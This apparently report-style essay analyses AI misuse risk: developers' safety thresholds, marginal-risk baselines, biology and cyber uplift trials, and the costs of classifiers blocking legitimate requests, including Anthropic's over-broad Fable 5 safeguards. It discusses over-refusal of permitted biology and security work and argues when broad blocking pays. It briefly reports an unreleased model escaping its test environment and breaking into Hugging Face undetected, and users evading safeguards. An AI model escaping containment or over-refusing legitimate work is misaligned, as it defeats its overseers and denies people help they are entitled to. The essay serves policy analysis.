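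### What triggers the companies' own safeguards

Lawmakers have largely left the limits to developers, so the companies' own frameworks matter a great deal. The table shows which biology and cyber abilities trigger extra safeguards at the three leading developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

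| Company and field | Ability that triggers safeguards | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology: known weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon | Keep strong classifiers, limit exemptions to trusted users and keep testing for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, biology: new weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use |
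| OpenAI, biology: High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, biology: Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make one without human help | Have safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, cyber: High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
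| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Have safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Give attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Show before release that safeguards make the risk acceptable |

Most of Anthropic's limits on hacking are outside its main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The current version, from July, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic sets out tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in a separate document written for California's law. It also changes its cyber safeguards through its usage policy. For example, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends them to new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

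Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, it recommends that developers have safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to get past reliably. Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as its existing ones, covering more kinds of use. It says it cannot commit to the stricter standard alone because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

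OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is more than a year old but seems to be the latest published version. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model was the first to reach the Critical level for cyber under the old framework. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the model's release, so even the highest threshold is a condition for release rather than a ban.

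A policy that requires "sufficient" safeguards leaves most of the decision unstated. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's misuse safeguards sensible in direction but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This ambiguity matters more than the exact wording of the capability thresholds, because nearly all leading models are approaching or passing them.

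Google DeepMind comes closest to defining its thresholds by risk, because they refer to expected harm. But it does not say how many deaths or how much damage counts as "severe", or how much additional harm is too much. The newest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the critical levels and adds "tracked" ones in some fields. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

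The companies also mean very different things by a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could count as catastrophic under California's law but would fall well below the harm that OpenAI's framework is designed to prevent. A company can therefore follow its best-known policy while taking risks that lawmakers consider catastrophic, which is one reason both companies keep separate documents for legal compliance.

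### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025. Its researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each. One researcher did most of the initial scoring, a second scored the governance criteria, and two more checked the results for consistency.

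Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices already in use.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and one showed no sign of having consulted the public. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

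These scores measure written commitments, which can be a poor guide to practice. A company would score badly if its policy was vague, even if its safeguards were excellent, and would score well if it promised a great deal but did little. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing test results that its framework had promised. A company could also score well for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

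Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it applies to a policy from May 2025. The current policy requires the company to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. That should help outsiders judge its risk tolerance. But the current policy also dropped the earlier promise to pause, so it is hard to say whether a new assessment would score it higher.

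### Who should set the limit?

AI companies mostly set their own limits today. The best argument for this is that they know their models best and can act fastest. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety measures could catch up. No US law required the pause, and a regulator would have needed months to reach the same decision.

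The argument against is that the company profits from the release while other people bear much of the risk. A company can also change its limit whenever it likes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a limit that the company can rewrite every month does not constrain it much. Under the current version, the chief executive and one other senior employee normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. The board and an independent trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

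A regulator can see confidential test results from every company and apply the same standard to all of them. It can also update a threshold without waiting for a new law. But officials may use this power for political ends or become too close to the companies they regulate. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the fear of political use, since the company has been a target of what he calls a "capricious executive branch". Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal would protect companies without making the government prove imminent catastrophe before it acts.

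A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk some people may impose on others, because voters can remove its members. It can also weigh medical benefits against the danger of an epidemic, which a safety regulator may have no authority to do. But legislatures are slow, and a number written into law can stay there after the reasons for it no longer apply. Anthropic's draft is an extreme case, because it would override state laws on frontier AI and never let the Commerce Department set a standard for what counts as a safe model. Only another act of Congress could tighten the rules.

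A public panel could give ordinary people time to hear from experts and consider trade-offs that opinion polls leave out. In England, NICE, which decides which treatments the health service should fund, set up a similar panel in 2002, a council of 30 members of the public, to advise it on questions such as whether a patient's age should matter. A panel on AI could consider whether a tool that saves 1,000 lives a year justifies a small chance of disaster. But nobody elects the members, and whoever chooses the experts and words the questions can influence the answer, so a panel is better suited to advising on a limit than to setting one.

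I think a legislature should set the maximum acceptable likelihood for each level of harm, after hearing from a public panel, and a regulator should turn those limits into tests and thresholds. Companies would choose their own safeguards and have to show that they are good enough. The main obstacle is probably political. A legislator who votes to allow a 1 in a million chance of 1,000 deaths is much easier to attack than one who votes for "reasonable" safeguards, even if the second law permits far more risk.

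## How much risk does an AI tool add, and compared with what?

Anyone who sets a limit on the harm an AI tool may do has to decide how much of the world's existing harm to count against the tool. Poisoners, hackers and fraudsters were all at work before chatbots existed. Marginal risk is the risk that a tool adds to a baseline, which is the situation chosen for comparison:

*marginal risk = risk with the tool − risk in the baseline*

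If criminals steal $100 million a year through some type of fraud, and would steal $104 million with a new chatbot on the market, the chatbot's marginal risk is $4 million a year. Koessler and colleagues advise stating marginal risk as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

### The dispute over open models

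Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy in 2024, during a dispute over open-weight models. Some researchers had warned that these models could teach anyone about pandemic viruses. Others answered that the same information was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the debate was heated partly because the two sides made different assumptions. They proposed assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search.

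Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

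Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such software and defenders could use it too. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make these images with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for people with no skill, and the defences were weak. Marginal risk can therefore be high even for a misuse that was already possible.

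The low rating for flaw-finding software depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it is much harder to justify now that models can carry out whole attacks. Estimates of marginal risk go out of date, so the date of an estimate matters as much as its baseline.

### Why not count all the harm?

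The argument for using marginal risk is that developers should not be blamed for information that a search engine already provides. If a chatbot refuses to say which common garden plants are poisonous, a worried parent loses a quick answer, but a would-be poisoner can easily find the information elsewhere online. A company held responsible for every poisoning its model might have informed would have to block most information about toxicology.

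Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability well. Researchers can still compare people who have a tool with people who don't.

Public information can still be very hard to use, which weakens the search-engine argument. An expert might need a month to find and understand facts scattered across a hundred papers, whereas a chatbot can assemble them in a minute and answer questions about whatever the reader didn't understand. The fairest test is therefore to give two groups the same task and the same time, give only one group the AI tool, and see which gets further.

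### One tool, four baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Williams and colleagues add two narrower baselines: the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

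The choice of baseline can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose a regulator allows a new AI tool to add at most $20 million a year to losses from online fraud. The figures in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Yearly losses in the baseline | Yearly losses with the new tool | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 million | $150 million, if it were the only AI tool | $50 million | fails |
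| The company's previous model | $125 million, if that were the only AI tool | $150 million, if it were the only AI tool | $25 million | fails |
| The riskiest competing model | $145 million, if that were the only AI tool | $150 million, if it were the only AI tool | $5 million | passes |
| All of today's AI tools | $148 million | $155 million, once it joins them | $7 million | passes |

A company deciding whether to release the tool has good reason to use today's AI tools as its baseline, because the $7 million is what the release would change. But that comparison leaves out the $48 million a year that existing AI tools have already added, so a government deciding whether AI has made fraud intolerable needs the baseline without AI. Comparing the tool with the company's previous model is similar to the French GAMAB rule for railways, and it sets a lax standard if the previous model was unsafe.

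Using the riskiest competitor as the baseline is the hardest choice to defend, since a single careless company could make every other product look acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also ask whether a company's own models belong in the baseline. If they do, the company can raise the baseline by releasing them.

Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. In the policies that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025, Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, while Microsoft included open-weight models in the comparison. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under Meta's wording, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could use the other one.

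### How small additions accumulate

Suppose today's AI tools cause 100 expected deaths a year, and each new release adds 10% to the total before it. After ten releases the total is

100 × 1.1^10 ≈ 259

After ten releases, the risk has grown about 2.6 times, although every company could truthfully report that its model added only 10%. The tenth release adds about 24 expected deaths, more than twice as many as the first, because it adds 10% to a larger total. After 50 releases, the total would be about 117 times the original.

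Real releases won't follow this pattern exactly. If each one added 10 deaths instead of 10%, the total after ten releases would be 200. A model that only repeats what others can do might add nothing. Still, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially if companies use existing models as the baseline. The warning applies especially to developers of open-weight models who compare each release with their own previous one. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version of this problem a "boiling frog" dynamic and note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

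One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If a regulator allowed AI to raise the risk by at most 50% above the original 100 deaths, the first four releases would pass, bringing the total to about 146, and the fifth would fail because it would raise the total to 161. The other remedy is an absolute cap, such as 150 expected deaths a year from all AI tools together. With a cap, regulators wouldn't have to reconstruct what the world was like in 2023, but they would have to estimate the total risk, which is harder to measure than a difference.

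Both remedies can be unfair to latecomers. The company with the fifth model would have to hold it back because of risks that four other companies had created, even if its model was the most useful of the five. A regulator could instead require the earlier companies to improve their safeguards, or give each company a share of the total, much as the officials who certified Concorde divided one target among 100 possible failures. No company can do either alone, because it has no authority over the others. Alaga and Chen's recommendations are more modest: developers should say which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

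### If rivals do not follow

Companies argue that one company's restraint changes little if its rivals do not follow. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, an attacker can use that one, and the stricter company has only inconvenienced its own customers. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' policies referred to competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Google DeepMind down for formally allowing such comparisons to justify releasing a model.

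The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allows the company to weaken its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. This last requirement prevents companies from undercutting each other's safeguards without limit, but it would still allow the rest to lower theirs to just above the level of the least careful company.

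A company may also misjudge its rival's model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. Judging a rival's model is harder, particularly because companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

Even if the company is right about its rival, Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk from misuse stays level only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Switching may be especially hard when the riskier model is open-weight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the danger from these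 models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

Letting each company count only the risk it adds also creates a logical problem. The forum post *marginal risk is bs*, which is about advanced AI in general rather than misuse, complains that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. A reply describes three hypothetical developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it would still be 96%. Each developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points and can say that stopping would make little difference, although together they make disaster almost certain.

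Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline for measuring risk, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

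The argument about rivals is strongest when a well-known open-weight model can already do the same thing, because nobody can withdraw that model. It is much weaker when the rival's model is hosted, since the rival could still fix its safeguards, and weakest when the rival's model does not exist yet.

### Trials of novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on what AI adds comes from experiments that measure uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in what people can do that results from access to AI. The change can be good or bad, since the same gain in laboratory skill would be welcome in a trainee technician but alarming in a terrorist.

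*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance in hands-on biology, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

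The AI group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to them towards the end of the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly what they could contribute if that safeguard failed.

On the main test, completing all three core tasks, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each task, including the tasks they did not finish.

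After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. The trial was also too small. Given the success rates it found, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

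Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks, and a novice has little chance of noticing the errors.

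These results surprised a group of specialists and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the trial reported that several people had lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results.

The trial is weaker evidence about the most dangerous users because it did not test experts or teams. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

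### Why tests on computers look more alarming

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. The 57 participants worked on tasks from eight sets of biology problems and questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also scored higher than experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had a comparable expert score.

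The study tested models of about the same age as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference. But its design was weaker. Ten participants with no scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical backgrounds each worked either with AI or without it. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

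The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. These novices could have gotten more out of the models, and more practice might increase the uplift without any new technology. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

The two studies are compatible if novices lack more than knowledge. A person who can use AI to answer a hard virology question may still contaminate the samples. A company that relies on written tests alone will therefore probably overestimate how much its model helps a novice in the laboratory. The gap between test results and laboratory performance could shrink if models get better at guiding people through practical work, or if automated laboratories do more of that work.

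Later models are more capable, but there is less evidence from people using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that current models can accurately guide a user through the laboratory production of a live virus. Accurate guidance is necessary for uplift, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow it. In tests Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates who used AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

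It is hard to run trials on people fast enough to keep up with new models. Four new leading models came out while the Cambridge trial was running, and according to METR's commentary, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The commentary recommends running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. This plan is sensible for hosted models, but a result six months after release comes too late for open-weight models.

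Risk does not rise by the same factor as uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One reason may be that an attacker also needs materials, money, time and a motive, which AI does much less to provide.

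### Evaluations of hacking

Most evaluations of cyber abilities test the model alone rather than people using it. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. A complete attack involves 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

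This evaluation had no human control group, so the clearest comparison is between one model and another. It also made the attack easier than many real ones, because the network had no staff defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that the newer model was more capable, but not that it could break into a well-defended bank.

Later evidence points to much stronger abilities. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level for cyber in August. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from its test environment, and that no one detected the break-in at the time. The incident was not a controlled evaluation, and no criminal was directing the model, but it shows that models can succeed against real targets as well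 as artificial ones.

A novice's lack of laboratory skill limits how much a model can help with a biological attack. But if a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, the novice may only need to choose a target and give an instruction, so the uplift could be nearly as large as the model's full ability unless safeguards stop it. An expert would gain less skill but could attack many more targets at once.

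Estimating the marginal risk from these abilities requires an estimate of what attackers would have done anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several types of attack, including a ransomware attack on a small company. For each type, it estimates the risk first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI, and then assuming that every attacker makes full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole. A regulator who wanted the marginal risk of one product would have to estimate how much less harm attackers would do if they had every AI tool except that one.

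### What attempted misuse shows

Companies' records give some idea of what people try to do with a model, beyond what trials show they could do. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or build biological weapons since the previous summer. According to The Decoder's summary, some of them received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

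The report is strong evidence that the safeguards failed in some cases, but weak evidence about how much harm resulted. Hundreds of users are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions, and some were probably curious, writing a thriller or testing the safeguards. The report also doesn't establish whether the guides gave anyone a better chance of success than a library would have. The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks with fast, tailored answers or simply make existing information easier to find.

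*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases from Anthropic's records, between December 2025 and August 2026, in which the company stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function experiments on dangerous viruses. Anthropic said it was hard to determine what the users intended. It did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat, but concluded that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" were routinely evading its access controls.

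Counts of attempts can also be too low. A company sees only what its monitoring catches, and skilled attackers hide their purpose or use an open-weight model on their own computers. If the count doubles after a company improves its monitoring, the number of dangerous people may not have changed.

A rough calculation shows what else a regulator would need to know. Suppose that 300 people ask for help with a biological weapon and that 1% of them, or three people, are serious. Without AI, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds

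3 × 1/10,000 × 0.4 × 100,000 = 12 expected deaths

With an uplift of 2.6, near the top of the range from the Cambridge trial, AI would add 48 deaths. If 10% of those who asked were serious instead of 1%, the 12 deaths would become 120, and if none were serious, AI would add no deaths. The chance of success without AI matters just as much, and it is even harder to estimate because so few people have ever tried. Better trials would narrow the range for uplift, but the share of people who are serious and their chance of success without AI would remain just as uncertain.

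## How many legitimate requests should a safeguard be allowed to block?

Very few of the people who use an AI tool intend harm, so even an accurate classifier mostly blocks honest requests. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then stops

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 malicious requests

and blocks

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 honest ones.

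That is about 1,000 honest requests for each malicious one. Doctors face the same problem when they screen the public for a rare disease. Healthy people so outnumber sick people that even a small error rate produces more false positives than true positives.

Catching more attackers barely changes the ratio of honest to malicious requests among those blocked. A classifier that caught every malicious request, instead of 99%, would stop only one more malicious request in every ten million requests. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would avoid blocking 9,900 honest requests per million, but ten out of every eleven blocked requests would still be honest.

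Wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate requests can be a minor nuisance or a serious obstacle, depending on where the errors fall and how many requests a task takes. If a safeguard made 10,000 errors in a million legitimate requests, and all of them fell on a group of 20,000 biology questions, biologists would lose half their answers and other users would lose none. If errors were instead independent, a programmer who sent 50 requests in a session would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99^50).

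### When is a block worth its cost?

A company can decide whether to block a request by comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, *L* the loss from answering a harmful request, and *B* the cost of blocking an honest one. Answering costs *p × L* on average, and blocking costs *(1 − p) × B*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p × L > (1 − p) × B*

which rearranges to

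*p > B ÷ (B + L)*

*L* is the extra expected harm from one answer, not the total damage from an attack. If answering a harmful request raises the chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by one in a million, *L* is $1 million. *B* is often a few minutes of somebody's time, valued at $10 in the table below.

| Loss from answering one harmful request (*L*) | Block if the chance of harm is above | Most honest requests worth blocking to stop one harmful one (*L ÷ B*) |
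|---|---|---|
| $90 | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| $990 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| $1 million | about 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| $1 billion | about 1 in 100 million | 100 million |

The right false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of misuse. In the opening example, a blocked request has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, so the classifier is worth having if *L* is more than about $10,000. It would be worth using against serious cyberattacks but not against petty fraud.

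A classifier can be worthwhile overall and still be too broad. Suppose the company widens it to catch 99.9% of malicious requests, and it then flags 5% of legitimate ones. Per million requests, the change blocks 40,000 more legitimate requests and stops 0.09 more malicious ones, or about one for every 440,000 legitimate ones blocked. It is worthwhile only if *L* is above about $4.4 million. A company should apply the test to each widening separately.

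For the most serious harms, the rule can justify blocking a whole subject. Without a classifier, every request in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious, so if *L* is above $1 million, answering nothing is better than answering everything. With the classifier, only about 0.1 malicious requests are expected among the roughly 990,000 it lets through, so answering those 990,000 is worthwhile until *L* reaches about $99 million.

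Risk tolerance determines how heavily to weigh *L*. Someone who gives preventing harm three times the weight of lost benefits, as in the earlier ALARP examples, would replace *L* with 3*L*. When *L* is much larger than *B*, that cuts the threshold to about a third, so they would accept blocking 300,000 legitimate requests to stop one harmful request, instead of 100,000. Someone who considers a catastrophe worse than the sum of its deaths would use a larger weight for biological weapons than for fraud.

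The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*. A classifier relies on how a request looks, and attackers try to make theirs look innocent. An innocent appearance is therefore less reassuring than it would otherwise be, which is one reason to block more requests than the simple calculation suggests.

Sending blocked requests to a less capable model lowers both *B* and *L*. A legitimate user still gets an answer, so *B* might fall from $10 to $1, and ten times as many wrongful blocks would be acceptable if *L* stayed the same. But an attacker gets that model's help too, so *L* shrinks to the additional harm that only the more capable model could do.

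### Claude Fable 5: block broadly, then narrow

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers sent most questions about biology and chemistry, along with requests related to hacking, to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at real scientific work.

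Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the model's safety tests, contains some evidence for that worry. In one exercise, six teams used the underlying model to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists produced better plans than any of the three teams with plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can partly replace scarce expertise, which would make *L* large.

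Anthropic says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a typical session had 50 requests and the blocks were independent, that would be about one request in 1,000. Biologists were blocked much more often than average because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the model's wide "safety margin", the range of requests that are blocked though probably harmless, works in cybersecurity. If requests are arranged from clearly safe to clearly dangerous, the classifier's boundary lies well inside the safe end. This catches more of the dangerous requests. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless. The formula omits this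 second benefit because it treats each request separately. A company may reasonably block a request with a tiny *p* because doing so helps keep minor jailbreaks from reaching more dangerous material.

Users quickly noticed that the safeguards were blocking legitimate requests. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French news report from June, describes security researchers' complaints that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a government order had forced it offline, with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task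 and that the over-blocking became a running joke.

These complaints show that the problem was real but not how common it was, since people rarely post about a request that worked.

In early August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what to permit and restrict, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients could more easily ask about symptoms and laboratory results, students could more easily learn biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology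 research or drug development.

The 85% figure shows a large improvement for ordinary users, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Anthropic gave no count of fallbacks before or after the change and no false-negative rate. It said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A classifier could achieve the same reduction by letting more dangerous requests through, and outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how much of this reduction came from doing so.

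Anthropic also defines a false positive narrowly, as a block on content that the classifier was not meant to cover. When an honest virologist asks about a virus and gets the less capable model, Anthropic does not count a false positive, because the classifier worked as intended. The broader definition would count it, because it includes any legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. A classifier could therefore have no false positives by Anthropic's definition and still make the more capable model useless to an entire profession.

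Anthropic defends the original block by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. A delay would have left everyone with the older model all the time, whereas the block left most people with it only when they asked about biology, so the block was clearly better than a delay. This argument is less convincing as a defence of the block's breadth, because Anthropic could have predicted before launch that patients would ask about blood tests. But writing those exceptions took several weeks, so exempting patients and students before launch would still have made programmers wait for the new model. Launching first is justified only if the developer fixes the errors soon afterwards, and the two months Anthropic took seem tolerable for a safeguard against biological weapons.

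### What later versions still block

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it kept the same biological safeguards but changed the cybersecurity ones. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), any user can ask it to find flaws in source code, the text programmers write. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive software. The distinction is sensible because defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. However, it also stops honest researchers from checking products whose makers keep the source code secret.

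Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic widened the safety margin again, but it still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A company that just moves a classifier's boundary can reduce false positives only by missing more harmful requests, and vice versa. A classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones can reduce both errors, which is why classifier research is so valuable to honest users.

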